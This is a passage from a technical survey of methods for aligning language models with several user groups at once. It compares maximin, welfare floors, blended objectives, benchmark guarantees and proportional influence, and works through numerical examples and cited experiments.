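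Mixing Preference Optimization (MPO) starts with a separate policy π_k for each group, which a developer can train with RLHF or DPO. It shifts each group's rewards so that the group's own policy scores 0 after subtracting the KL penalty. Any shared policy π then scores −η × KL(π ‖ π_k) for group k. Maximin therefore means finding the policy whose largest divergence from any group's own policy is as small as possible. Each group's result is measured against the best it could have had.

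The solution is a weighted geometric mean of the separate policies,

π proportional to π_1^(λ_1) × … × π_K^(λ_K),

where the weights λ_k are at least 0 and add up to 1. An algorithm finds the weights by sampling responses, with no further reinforcement learning.

Suppose both groups in the running example answer with β = 4, the reference gives all three responses equally often, and η = 0.4. The majority's own policy gives A 95% of the time and C 5%, and the minority's gives B 98% and C 2%. Using each policy half the time would almost never produce C, and each group would get about 0.50. The geometric mean gives C 68% of the time, B 19% and A 13%, because a response needs some support from both policies to get a high probability. Each group then gets about 0.60.

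Noise still affects the result under MPO, but in this example the effect is reversed. If the minority answers with β = 1, its own policy stays close to the reference, so a shared policy that mostly ignores the minority diverges little from the minority's policy. The minority then gets 0.33 and the majority 0.80.

Wang and colleagues tested MPO on Qwen 2.5-7B with three aims in place of groups of people: being helpful, harmless and humorous. They compared it with MaxMin-RLHF and with Reward Soups, which averages the parameters of the separate models. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judged each model's answers against those of the reference model. The table shows the mean and the lowest of the three win rates.

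| Method | Mean, η = 0.1 | Lowest, η = 0.1 | Mean, η = 0.5 | Lowest, η = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward Soups | 53.5% | 44.8% | 51.9% | 50.0% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 50.7% | 44.6% | 51.6% | 46.1% |
| MPO | 51.2% | 46.3% | 55.0% | 53.1% |

With the weaker penalty, MPO raised the lowest win rate by 1.5 points over Reward Soups and lowered the mean by 2.4. All three methods were also less helpful than the reference model. With the stronger penalty, MPO was best on both measures. It takes less compute to train than MaxMin-RLHF, but developers have to keep all the separate models in memory and find new weights whenever they add an aim.

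### Average and worst-group results together

*SharedRep-RLHF* and MPO keep the maximin objective. Other researchers have looked for training rules that give the worst-served group priority without ignoring the rest. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) optimises a separate reward for each type of preference. In a controlled experiment, this narrowed the gaps between groups and made the model more accurate across them.

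*APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) gives a more detailed comparison, in a setting where each group keeps its preference data private and sends the developer only scores for the model's responses. The developer can train on the average score, on the lowest score, or on a combination whose weights change during training. The third option is the paper's own method, and it bases each group's weight on a running average of that group's past scores. A group whose running average is 0.1 lower than another's gets about 2.7 times the weight, and no group's weight reaches zero. Once the groups' scores are nearly equal, the method goes back to a plain average.

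Srewa and colleagues tested the three rules on models with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters. In one task, the models predicted how people in different countries would split across the answers to a survey question, and a score of 1 meant a perfect match. The adaptive rule had the highest average and the highest worst-country score on all three models. On Gemma-2-2B, these were 0.861 and 0.843. Training on the lowest score did worse on both measures, including the worst-country score it was meant to maximise. They suggest that this rule discards useful information from the other groups' scores, and that learning may stall once the worst-served group improves. The small gap between 0.861 and 0.843 suggests that one prediction could suit all the countries fairly well.

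Results were more mixed for demographic groups within the United States. When Llama-3.2-3B ranked the possible answers, training on the lowest score gave an average of 0.434 and a worst-group score of 0.294. The adaptive rule raised the average by 0.065, to 0.499, but lowered the worst-group score by 0.009, to 0.285. When the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, predicted how each group's answers would divide, training on the lowest score gave the higher average, 0.823 against 0.780. All these tests used another model's predictions of each group's opinions for both training and grading, so the scores do not measure how satisfied the people in any group would be.

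## Raising the average subject to a minimum

Training only for the worst-served group can greatly reduce everyone else's welfare, as in the choice between D and E, and in some of the tests above it did not even help that group. A developer who wants to give the worst-off some priority can combine average and worst-group welfare into one score, or maximise average welfare on condition that the minority gets at least a set amount.

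### Blending the two measures

The blended objective is

(1 − χ) × average welfare + χ × worst-group welfare,

where χ is between 0 and 1. In the running example, A scores 0.80 − 0.80χ and C scores 0.68 − 0.08χ. The maximin lottery scores 0.636 whatever χ is, because its average and its minimum are the same.

| χ | Best lottery | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/6 | Always A | 0.80 | 0 |
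| 1/6 to 6/11 | Always C | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Above 6/11 | 10/11 C, 1/11 B | 0.636 | 0.636 |

Increasing χ from 0.16 to 0.17 raises the minority's welfare from 0 to 0.60, but increasing it further to 0.54 changes nothing. An equal mixture of A and C lies on the frontier, but no value of χ makes it the only best choice. Both measures change at a constant rate between A and C, so their blend is highest at A or at C, except when χ is exactly 1/6 and all mixtures of the two tie.

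The thresholds also depend on group shares. If the minority were 10% of users, the switch from A to C would happen at χ = 0.26, so a developer who had chosen χ = 0.2 for the original population would now serve A.

Ramesh and colleagues define a blend of this kind for training losses:

(1 − χ) × (μ_1 L_1 + … + μ_K L_K) + χ × (the largest L_k),

where the developer chooses the weights μ_k. In their game between the policy and an opponent, the opponent now controls only a fraction χ of the weight on the groups. They leave the tuning of χ to future work and report no experiments with it.

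With a blend of losses, the policy changes gradually as χ increases, because the logistic loss is curved. Suppose A and C are the only responses, β = 4, η = 1, the reference gives each response half the time, and the weights μ_k equal the group shares. The policy then gives A 63% of the time at χ = 0, 57% at χ = 0.12, and 50% at χ = 0.24 and above, the same split that minimising the largest loss produced earlier.

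### Setting a floor

A welfare floor lets the developer choose any point on the frontier. If the floor for the minority is 0.3, the best lottery picks A or C with equal probability and gives an average welfare of 0.74.

A floor protects only the group it applies to. If the developer set the minority's floor at 0.8, the best lottery would be half C and half B. The majority would get 0.35 and the average would be 0.44.

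Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, work out how to train a policy with a floor. Two sources, a target population and a protected group, label the same pairs of responses. Each source follows a Bradley–Terry model with its own reward, r_1 for the target population and r_2 for the protected group. The policy should maximise

average r_1 under π − η × KL(π ‖ π_ref),

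subject to: average r_2 under π ≥ f,

where f is the floor. The standard way to handle such a condition is to move it into the objective with a multiplier λ ≥ 0, which gives the Lagrangian

average r_1 − η × KL(π ‖ π_ref) + λ × (average r_2 − f).

For a fixed λ, this is ordinary tuning on the combined reward r_1 + λr_2. The best policy therefore has the same exponential form as before:

π_λ(a) is proportional to π_ref(a) × e^((r_1(a) + λr_2(a))/η).

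This leaves only λ to find. Suppose r_1 is each response's average utility in the running example and r_2 is its utility to the minority. Suppose also that the reference gives all three responses equally often and that η = 0.05.

| λ | A | C | Minority | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 8% | 0.05 | 0.79 |
| 0.1 | 77% | 23% | 0.14 | 0.77 |
| 0.2 | 50% | 50% | 0.30 | 0.74 |
| 0.3 | 23% | 77% | 0.46 | 0.71 |

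The protected group's welfare never falls as λ rises, so a simple search works. The algorithm starts at λ = 0 and stops if the policy already meets the floor. Otherwise it adjusts λ and recomputes the policy, raising λ in proportion to any shortfall and lowering it if the group has more than the floor requires.

The final λ is how much average welfare the developer gives up for each extra unit of worst-group welfare. At a floor of 0.3, λ is 0.2, which matches the frontier, where each 0.1 gained by the minority lowered the average by 0.02. A blend fixes this rate instead of the floor. While the minority is the worst-off group, χ corresponds to λ = χ/(1 − χ), so the thresholds of 1/6 and 6/11 correspond to λ = 0.2 and λ = 1.2.

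If the target population is everyone, its pooled choices usually do not follow a single Bradley–Terry model, because people's tastes differ. With two groups, the developer can instead treat the majority as the target population. When the floor is binding, the minority's welfare is fixed at the minimum, so maximising the majority's welfare also maximises the average, apart from a rescaling of the KL penalty. Targeting the majority also avoids comparing the strength of the two groups' preferences. With three or more groups, averaging over the unprotected ones requires such comparisons again.

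Each protected group can have its own floor and multiplier. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes the usual practice, which alternates between improving the policy for fixed multipliers and raising the multiplier of any floor that the policy misses. A single policy must be able to meet all the floors. If both floors in the running example were 0.65, which no policy can achieve, the multipliers would keep rising without reaching a solution.

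### What the floor guarantee covers

With limited data, the fitted rewards contain errors. Let ε_1 and ε_2 be the largest errors in any response's reward for the target population and the protected group. Latham and Moharrami prove that, with high probability, after T steps of the search,

shortfall below the floor ≤ ε_2 + LR/(T + 1),

loss in the objective ≤ min(2ε_1, ε_1²/(2η)) + R × ε_2,

where R is an upper limit on λ and L limits how quickly protected welfare responds to λ. Both errors shrink in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of comparisons. With four times as much data, the protected group's term halves, while the target population's term, once its error is small, falls to a quarter. Accuracy about the protected group therefore matters more, both for meeting the floor and for the cost of doing so.

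A more cautious version aims for f + ε_2 instead of f and finds λ by repeatedly halving an interval. The resulting policy meets the true floor with high probability. If the minority's estimated rewards in the running example could be wrong by 0.1, the developer would aim for 0.4. This would lower the average by 0.02 if the estimates were accurate, and by 0.04 if they were 0.1 too low. If the algorithm can't find a policy that meets the raised floor, it stops and reports this.

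The proofs make strong assumptions: each reward is a weighted sum of known features, the reference gives every response some probability, and some policy exceeds the floor by a margin. The algorithm also needs exact averages over a known set of prompts and exact probabilities for every response, which is realistic for a short list of candidate responses but not for a model that can write any text. The floor applies to the average over prompts, not to each prompt.

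The constants can also be very large. The basic error bound contains the factor 2 + e^(2B) + e^(−2B), where B limits the size of the rewards. This factor is about 57 when B = 2. In Latham and Moharrami's experiment, the corresponding quantity was about 116, which makes the basic bound useless there.

That experiment used about 74,000 comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset that records which of two responses is safer and which is more helpful. The two sources were the safety and helpfulness labels, not two groups of people. The policy chose between the recorded responses to maximise safety, subject to a helpfulness floor set at 70% of the possible improvement over the reference. On the training data, helpfulness rose from −0.887 to −0.648, just short of the floor of −0.647, and safety rose from −1.900 to −1.603. On about 7,000 test comparisons, the policy met the floor. The experiment used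 the same fitted rewards for training and scoring, so the result shows that the search for λ works, but not that anyone was better off. The step sizes were a practical shortcut that the theorem does not cover.

### Where zero lies

A floor of 0.3 is meaningful only if the scale has a fixed zero, and comparisons do not determine one. Suppose the fitted rewards for the minority are −0.6 for A, 0.4 for B and 0 for C, instead of 0, 1 and 0.6. Both sets fit the data equally well. But a floor of 0.3 on the shifted scale is 0.9 on the original one, so the developer would have to serve B 75% of the time, and the average would fall to 0.32.

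As Latham and Moharrami point out, an absolute floor therefore requires calibration, which means tying the scale to something outside the comparisons. A developer could, for example, ask members of the group which responses they find barely acceptable and set the floor there.

A floor relative to the reference model requires the group's welfare to exceed its welfare under the reference by at least a set amount. It does not need a zero point on the welfare scale, because any shift in the scale cancels out. But the level of welfare it guarantees depends on the reference. If the reference gives A 90% of the time, C 9% and B 1%, the minority's welfare starts at 0.064, and a requirement to leave the minority no worse off would still allow the developer to give A 89% of the time. If the reference gave the three responses equally often, the same requirement would guarantee the minority 0.53.

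The unit remains a problem even for a relative floor, because the same gain in utility produces a larger gain in fitted reward for a group that answers more consistently. A floor set as a fraction of the possible improvement, as in the PKU-SafeRLHF experiment, avoids both problems. With the 90% reference, a floor at a quarter of the possible improvement gives the minority about 0.30. A floor at 70%, as in the experiment, would give the minority 0.72 and leave the majority with 0.49.

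### Choosing a welfare function

A developer can also state a welfare function and choose the policy that scores highest on it, instead of setting a floor. In *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024) separate learning what each group wants from deciding how to combine the groups' interests. In their example, half the population values three responses at 1, 1/2 and 0, and the other half values them at 0, 1/2 and 1. When the two halves' choices are pooled, every comparison between two responses splits evenly, and all three responses have the same average value, so neither pooled data nor average welfare ranks the middle response highest. The minimum and the geometric mean both rank it highest, but the developer needs to know which half made each choice to use them.

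Their method works as follows:

1. Fit a reward for each group, assuming that a few shared features underlie all of them.
2. Work out which other rewards for each group are also plausible given the data.
3. Score each policy with the chosen welfare function, using the least favourable plausible rewards, and pick the policy with the highest score.

The pessimism in the third step keeps the method from choosing a response that looks good only because few people have compared it. Zhong and colleagues prove upper bounds of the same order on the loss for the average, the geometric mean and the minimum. Each bound shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons from the group that supplied the fewest. By this measure, none of the three is harder to learn than the others, but the true difficulty could still differ because these are only upper bounds.

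The method gives every group the same weight, whatever its size. Its guarantees with rewards cover only policies that give one fixed response to each prompt. In the running example, equal weights give A and B an average of 0.5 and C an average of 0.65. C also has the highest geometric mean and the highest minimum, so it ranks first under all three welfare functions. Weighting the average by population puts A first instead, so the group weights matter more here than the welfare function.

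The choice of zero point also affects the geometric mean. A geometric mean requires positive numbers, so Zhong and colleagues add a constant, C_0, to every reward, and they note that the choice of C_0 can change which policy is best. A larger constant makes the geometric mean behave more like the plain average, because differences between groups become small relative to the total. A developer who picks a large C_0 to make sure every reward is positive therefore removes much of the priority for the worst-off.

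Within the isoelastic family, only the average is unaffected when each group's zero moves separately, and only the geometric mean is unaffected when each group's unit changes. Nash bargaining has both advantages because it takes the geometric mean of each group's gain over a baseline. But if the baseline is the reference model, that model's bias carries over to the solution. With the 90% reference, the majority starts at 0.963 and has little to gain, so the bargaining solution serves A about 88% of the time and C 12%, which leaves the minority with only 0.07.

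Zhong and colleagues tested the method in a simulation with 24 groups, three prompts and nine responses. It came closer to the best possible geometric mean than fitting each group separately did, and much closer than pooling did. Pooling did badly even when every group had equal total weight, so unequal amounts of data were not the main problem. The simulation used no language model. The theory assumes that people answer honestly, but Zhong and colleagues acknowledge later work showing that people can sometimes gain from misreporting under rules like theirs.

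### Adapting the weights during training

Srewa and colleagues designed APPA to give more weight to groups with low past scores. It needs neither a floor nor a fixed χ. The table shows its results when models ranked the possible answers to survey questions. Each cell gives the average score over groups, then the worst group's score.

| Groups and model | Train on average | Train on lowest | APPA |
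|---|---|---|---|
| Countries, Gemma-2-2B | 0.469 / 0.359 | 0.475 / 0.420 | 0.511 / 0.461 |
| Countries, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.526 / 0.417 | 0.451 / 0.431 | 0.536 / 0.487 |
| Countries, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.416 / 0.353 | 0.422 / 0.409 | 0.442 / 0.429 |
| US groups, Gemma-2-2B | 0.518 / 0.309 | 0.500 / 0.312 | 0.503 / 0.315 |
| US groups, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.475 / 0.270 | 0.434 / 0.294 | 0.499 / 0.285 |
| US groups, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.424 / 0.210 | 0.428 / 0.237 | 0.450 / 0.230 |

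For countries, APPA was best on both measures with every model. For groups within the United States, training on the lowest score did slightly better than APPA for the worst group in two of the three models, and training on the average gave Gemma-2-2B the highest average.

Srewa and colleagues report that APPA improves the worst group's score by up to 28% over training on the average. That figure comes from the first row, where the score rises from 0.359 to 0.461. But the original Gemma model already scored 0.434 for its worst country. An initial round of fine-tuning on the most common answers lowered this to 0.329, so much of the 28% gain recovers what that fine-tuning lost. Compared with the original model, APPA improves the score by about 6%.

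The averages in the table count every group equally, so they are not average welfare in the sense used here. The priority for low-scoring groups depends on a temperature setting, which Srewa and colleagues fixed at 0.1 throughout. If APPA's combined score were a simple weighted average, with no switch back to equal weights, this setting would produce a mix of about 96% C and 4% B in the running example. The majority would get 0.67 and the minority 0.62. At any temperature above about 0.18, the model would always serve C. A developer would have trouble predicting either result from the setting alone.

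### What the designer must specify

| Method | What the designer sets | What comparisons leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Blend of welfare | χ and the groups' weights in the average | Each group's zero and unit |
| Absolute floor | The protected group and its minimum | That group's zero and unit |
| Floor relative to the reference | The reference model and the required gain | The unit, unless the required gain is zero or a fraction of the possible gain |
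| Geometric mean | The groups' weights and the added constant | Each group's zero |
| Nash bargaining | The groups' weights and a baseline | Nothing further, once the baseline is fixed |
| APPA | How to score each group, the temperature, how fast old scores fade, and when to return to equal weights | Whether equal scores mean equal welfare |

The table leaves out the units needed to average over several groups, which every method that uses such an average requires.

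A floor is the easiest of these settings to explain to the people it affects, because it is the minimum they will get. The resulting loss in average welfare is harder to predict, but after training the multiplier measures how fast average welfare falls as the floor rises. In the running example, a developer who set the floor at 0.61 would find a multiplier of 1.2. Lowering the floor by 0.01 would then recover more than half of the average welfare lost by raising it from 0.5 to 0.6.

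## What it means to guarantee something to every group

With a floor, a developer promises a group at least a set level of welfare. Under maximin, the developer promises to make the lowest group welfare as high as possible, whatever level that turns out to be. A developer can also promise every group that it will do nearly as well as it would have if the developer had chosen a lottery for that group alone. These promises have different consequences when one group fares badly whatever the model does.

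### A group with a low ceiling

Write W_k(π) for the welfare of group k under policy π. The group benchmark, W_k^max, is the highest welfare that any single permitted lottery could give the group. The promises are then:

- a floor: W_k(π) ≥ f for every group, where the developer chooses f;
- maximin: the smallest W_k(π) is as large as any policy can make it;
- a benchmark promise: W_k(π) ≥ W_k^max / D for every group, with the same D for all of them.

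The ratio W_k^max / W_k(π) is the group's distortion, so D caps it. Brodkey and colleagues pursue the benchmark promise for language models.

Suppose that 10% of the users in the running example write in a language the model handles badly, so that A, B and C each have a utility of 0.2 for them. The original majority and minority now make up 72% and 18% of users, and each user's group is available to the model.

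| What the majority and minority receive | Majority | Minority | Low-ceiling group | Largest distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each group's favourite | 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 1 |
| C for both | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 1.67 |
| A for the majority; 80% A, 20% B for the minority | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 5 |
| Own favourite 20% of the time, the other group's 80% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 5 |

Worst-group welfare is 0.2 in every row, and no policy can raise it because the low-ceiling group cannot get more than 0.2. Maximin therefore ranks all four policies equally and guarantees the other groups only 0.2. A common floor has the same problem, because no policy can meet one above 0.2. The developer could set a separate floor for each group, but would need to know what each group can achieve. The benchmark promise adjusts the floor for each group automatically. With D = 1.25, it guarantees the majority and the minority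 0.80 each and the low-ceiling group 0.16, and only the policy in the top row meets these guarantees.

The problem also affects training. MaxMin-RLHF updates the policy to raise the lowest group reward. If the fitted rewards match the utilities and the reference gives the three responses equally often, the majority starts at 0.57 and the minority at 0.53. Every update then uses the low-ceiling group's reward, which no policy change can raise, so the other groups stay at their starting values.

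Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021) point out in *Lexicographically Fair Learning* that with more than two groups, maximin solutions can treat everyone except the worst-off group very differently. They recommend leximin, which in this example would also raise the majority and the minority to 1. But small errors can change what leximin selects. In a version of their example, policy P gives three groups 0.5, 0.5 and 1, and policy Q gives them 0.49, 1 and 0.5. Leximin selects P, which has the higher minimum. If the developer underestimates the best possible minimum by 0.005, an equal mixture of P and Q also meets the estimated minimum. The mixture gives the groups 0.495, 0.75 and 0.75, and leximin now selects it because its second-lowest welfare is higher. The error of 0.005 thus lowers the third group's welfare by 0.25. Diana and colleagues define an approximate version of leximin that allows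 for this instability.

The weakness of the benchmark promise is that it does not require the developer to raise a low benchmark, for instance by writing better answers in the neglected language. A tight KL limit can also lower a benchmark. In the earlier example with a limit of 0.5 and a reference that strongly favoured A, the minority's best permitted lottery gave it only 0.33, so a distortion of 1 would still leave the minority at 0.33.

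Distortion has an advantage when utilities are hard to compare between groups, because multiplying all of a group's utilities by the same number leaves its distortion unchanged. A guarantee on distortion therefore doesn't require a common unit. It does require a meaningful zero point, since adding 1 to every utility in the table would lower a distortion of 5 to 1.67 without changing what anyone receives.

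### Multi-group learning

The benchmark promise comes from research on prediction. Blum and Lykouris (2019), in *Advancing subgroup fairness via sleeping experts*, consider decisions such as who should get a loan or a place in an honors class. Many definitions of fairness require equal error rates across groups. A developer can meet that requirement by deliberately making worse predictions for the group with fewer errors. In medicine, that could mean treating the majority badly because data about a minority are scarce. Blum and Lykouris argue that in such settings each group wants good predictions rather than equally good ones. They call a rule unfair to a group if another available rule would do significantly better for that group.

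In their method, people arrive one at a time, and each group has its own prediction rules, which are active only for its members. The algorithm chooses among the active rules, favouring those with better records, and updates the records after each outcome. As more members of a group arrive, the algorithm's average loss on them approaches that of the group's best rule or falls below it. The same holds for the population as a whole. So no group would gain much by leaving to set up, for example, its own lending agency. However, a group can sometimes gain by withholding some of its rules from the standard algorithms.

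Rothblum and Yona (2021), in *Multi-group Agnostic PAC Learnability*, turned the idea into a general definition for learning from a fixed dataset. A predictor f must satisfy

loss of f on group g ≤ lowest loss on g of any rule in the benchmark class + ε

for every listed group g. Suppose a large group and a small group each have a rule that predicts almost perfectly for them and badly for the other group. Ordinary training can settle for the large group's rule, since the small group barely affects the average loss. The definition excludes that rule because a much better one exists for the small group. Rothblum and Yona warn that the guarantee is only as good as the groups and the benchmark class. A decision-maker who wanted to discriminate against a group could leave it off the list or choose a class containing only bad rules for it.

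Tosh and Hsu (2021), in *Simple and near-optimal algorithms for hidden stratification and multi-group learning*, give a medical example of why such a guarantee matters. A model that detects lung cancer can have high overall accuracy while missing a rare, aggressive type. They prove that for a finite list of groups, a single randomised predictor can do almost as well on each group as one trained for that group alone.

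Comparing each group's result with the best possible for that group also stops unavoidable losses from dominating training. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) gives an example in which two sources of data share one estimate, which must be either 0.3 or 0.6. One source always produces 0.1, and the other produces 0 or 1 with equal probability.

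| Estimate | Squared error, constant source | Squared error, random source | Largest error | Largest excess over the source's best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

Minimising the largest error selects 0.6, which improves the random source by 0.03 and makes the constant source worse by 0.21. Most of the random source's error is unavoidable. If each source's lowest achievable error is subtracted first, minimising the largest remaining error selects 0.3. To apply this rule, a developer has to estimate every group's lowest achievable error. *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (2023) does this by training a separate model for each group alongside the shared one.

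Minimising the largest shortfall from a group's benchmark can still neglect a group. In another of Agarwal and Zhang's examples, restated as welfare, two groups have benchmarks of 1 and 0.6. Policy X gives them 0.5 and 0.1, policy Y gives them 0.49 and 0.6, and policy Z gives them 1 and 0. The largest shortfall is 0.5 under X, 0.51 under Y and 0.6 under Z, so the rule selects X, although Y would give the second group 0.5 more and the first 0.01 less.

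The difficulty arises because no available policy brings both groups close to their benchmarks. This is often true of shared lotteries. In the original running example, the most a shared lottery can guarantee both groups is 0.636, a distortion of 1.57. If K groups each want a different response and value the others at 0, every shared lottery leaves some group with a distortion of at least K. A benchmark promise with a small D therefore usually requires a policy that can distinguish between the groups.

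### Multicalibration

A separate line of research offers a different guarantee for overlapping groups. A predictor is calibrated if, among the cases where it predicts an 80% chance of an event, the event happens about 80% of the time, and likewise for every other prediction. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, introduced multicalibration, which requires calibration within every listed group.

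Calibration for one large group can hide unfair treatment. Suppose a bank assigns every member of a poor community the community's average chance of repaying a loan. The predictions are calibrated for the community, but the bank will turn down members who would very probably repay. If those members also form a listed group, multicalibration requires accurate predictions for them too.

Multicalibration concerns the accuracy of predictions, not how well anyone fares as a result. At β = 4 in the running example, 77% of the majority and 8% of the minority choose A over C. A model that predicts these rates is calibrated within both groups, but a developer could still use it to justify always serving A, which gives the minority nothing. The benchmark promise rules out that policy, and a developer can keep the promise without predicting any probabilities. The two ideas are still mathematically close,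 and Rothblum and Yona build their learning algorithm from a stricter variant of multicalibration.

### When a user belongs to several groups

If groups do not overlap, a developer can keep the benchmark promise by running NLHF separately on each group's comparisons. The distortion bound for NLHF then applies within every group. This method fails when groups overlap, because someone in several groups receives only one lottery.

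*Group-realizable multi-group learning by minimizing empirical risk* (Ardeshir, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of the conflict, restated here in terms of responses. Each user has utility 1 for one of two responses and 0 for the other.

| Users | Share | Prefer A | Prefer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 55, outside Brazil | 1/3 | 50% | 50% |
| Over 55, in Brazil | 1/3 | 67% | 33% |
| 55 or under, in Brazil | 1/3 | 0% | 100% |

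The best single response for the over-55s is A, which gives them 0.58. The best for people in Brazil is B, which gives them 0.67. These choices conflict for Brazilians over 55, who belong to both groups. But the developer can serve A to everyone over 55 and B to younger Brazilians. The over-55s then get their benchmark of 0.58, and people in Brazil get 0.83, which is above their benchmark of 0.67.

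If the developer knew everyone's utilities, a similar policy would always exist. It would divide users by their exact combination of group memberships and give each combination its own best lottery. Each combination would then do at least as well as it would under the best lottery for any group it belongs to. Since a group's welfare is an average over its combinations, every group would reach its benchmark.

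This argument requires each person to count equally in every group they belong to. Blum and Lykouris show that the guarantee can be impossible when each group's error is measured differently, such as by the plain average of its false-positive and false-negative rates. Wrongly approving a loan applicant who would default raises the false-positive rate a lot in a group with few such people, but only slightly in a group with many. If an applicant belongs to both groups and it is uncertain whether they would repay, keeping the first group's error low may require refusing them, while keeping the second's low may require approving them.

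When utilities are unknown, learning separately for each combination of groups is difficult because K groups can produce up to 2^K combinations. Ten groups can produce 1,024, and twenty can produce more than a million. If 100,000 comparisons were spread evenly over 1,024 combinations, each would have about 98, and in practice many would have far fewer. In one of Blum and Lykouris's settings, where getting feedback adds to the learner's loss, learning separately for each combination multiplies the bound on a group's excess loss by 2^(K/3), which is about 10 for ten groups and about 100 for twenty.

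The number of possible combinations of groups is lower if nobody belongs to many groups. With twenty groups and at most three memberships per person, there are only 1,351. *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle* (2026) shows that, under a limit of this kind, an algorithm can learn from the smallest possible amount of data, up to logarithmic factors, by repeatedly running an ordinary training routine that finds the best single rule for a dataset.

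Diana and colleagues add that training separate models prevents a small group from benefiting from what a model learns about related groups. They also note that using protected characteristics to make decisions is illegal in some important applications, which could restrict any group-conditioned policy. GLHF avoids separate learning problems by training one policy for all the listed groups, but it still needs to know which groups each user belongs to.

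### Whether promises to groups protect the average

A developer who keeps the benchmark promise to every group might expect the population as a whole to do well too. This is true if the groups do not overlap and together include everyone. Let q be the permitted lottery with the highest average welfare. If every group's distortion is at most D, then

W(π) = p_1 W_1(π) + … + p_K W_K(π)

≥ (p_1 W_1^max + … + p_K W_K^max) / D

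≥ (p_1 W_1(q) + … + p_K W_K(q)) / D = W(q) / D.

The first line splits the average by group, the second applies the promise, and the third holds because no permitted lottery gives a group more than its benchmark. Population distortion is therefore also at most D. In the running example, both benchmarks are 1, so a promise with D = 1.25 guarantees an average of at least 0.80, which is what the best single lottery achieves.

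When groups overlap, the first line fails because some people count more than once. Brodkey and colleagues give an example with three equally common types of user, all of whom have utility 1 for A and 0 for B. Suppose the types are again the over-55s outside Brazil, the over-55s in Brazil and the younger Brazilians, and the policy gives A only to the over-55s in Brazil.

| | Welfare delivered | Benchmark | Distortion |
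|---|---|---|---|
| Over 55 | 1/2 | 1 | 2 |
| In Brazil | 1/2 | 1 | 2 |
| Whole population | 1/3 | 1 | 3 |

The well-served third of the population makes up half of each group, so both groups are better off on average than the population as a whole. More groups can widen this gap. If K groups share the same well-served core and each also contains its own equally large set of badly served people, every group has a distortion of 2, while the population has a distortion of K + 1.

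Even a distortion of 1 in every group does not guarantee the highest possible average welfare. Suppose instead that the older Brazilians want B, everyone else wants A, and the policy always serves B. Half of each group gets its preferred response, and no single lottery could do better for either group, so both have a distortion of 1. But average welfare is only 1/3, and always serving A would raise it to 2/3.

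The simplest remedy is to add the whole population to the list of groups, so that it also gets a benchmark promise. With D = 2, this would rule out the policy in the table.

The transfer also works when each group's members agree closely enough. Brodkey and colleagues define a group's residual loss as the gap between what its members would get if each received their own favourite response and what the group's best permitted lottery gives them. For any set of groups that together include everyone, average welfare falls short of giving everybody their favourite by at most the sum of

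p_k × (residual loss of k + W_k^max − W_k(π))

over those groups. Each person's shortfall is at least zero, so counting some people twice can only make the sum larger. In both Brazilian examples the sum is 2/3, which is exactly the loss. If every residual loss is zero and every group reaches its benchmark, the sum is zero and everyone gets their favourite. A group whose members share a favourite has no residual loss, provided the KL limit allows the model always to serve it.

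### Influence in proportion to numbers

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, propose giving each group influence in proportion to its size. In their opening example, 51% of people prefer one response and 49% prefer another. RLHF and NLHF without a KL limit always give the first response, and a shift of two percentage points reverses the outcome. Their proposal requires the probability of each response to be at least α times the share of people who like it best, where α is at most 1.

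When α = 1, the rule is equivalent to picking a person at random and serving that person's favourite, which economists call random dictatorship. In the running example, it serves A 80% of the time and B 20%. The majority gets 0.80, the minority gets 0.20, and the average is 0.68. Always serving C has the same average but gives the minority 0.60. Random dictatorship never serves C because C is nobody's favourite. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their definition considers only top choices.

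Pairwise comparisons do not always show how many people rank each response first. Suppose half of a population ranks three responses A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every comparison splits evenly. The comparisons also split evenly if half ranks them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B, but now B is the first choice of half the population and A of nobody. Kim and colleagues therefore work out what share of the population could favour each response, given the comparisons, and choose a policy that meets a weaker version of the proportional rule. Their method needs no group labels, and it limits how much a group can gain by misreporting its preferences, with a tighter limit for smaller groups.

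Proportional influence offers a small group much less than the benchmark promise does. Under random dictatorship, the minority in the running example has a distortion of 5, and a similar group with a 2% share would have a distortion of 50. The benchmark promise uses the same D for every group, however small. But it may be impossible to keep that promise if the model has no information about who is asking. Random dictatorship still gives the minority 0.20, compared with 0 under NLHF.

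## One policy for overlapping groups

Groupwise learning from human feedback (GLHF), which Brodkey and colleagues published in October 2026, aims to keep the benchmark promise for overlapping groups. It learns one lottery per group and blends them for people in more than one group, which avoids a separate lottery for every combination of memberships. It needs only one comparison from each user.

The design comes from research on prediction. Blum and Lykouris's method keeps a separate record for every pairing of a group with a prediction rule, so it can't handle an infinite set of rules, or of lotteries. *Oracle Efficient Algorithms for Groupwise Regret* (Acharya, Arunachaleswaran and colleagues, 2023) replaced those records with one learner per group and an outer layer that weights the learners. In a test on patients' medical costs, with groups based on age, sex and smoking, this method predicted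 better in every group than a single regression for everybody. In some groups it also beat the best linear model for that group alone, because people in several groups got a blend of models.

A comparison gives an algorithm less information than a medical bill does. Once the bill is known, the algorithm can calculate how wrong any prediction would have been. A comparison shows only which of two responses one user preferred, so GLHF has to estimate how well each lottery would have done.

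### One lottery and one weight per group

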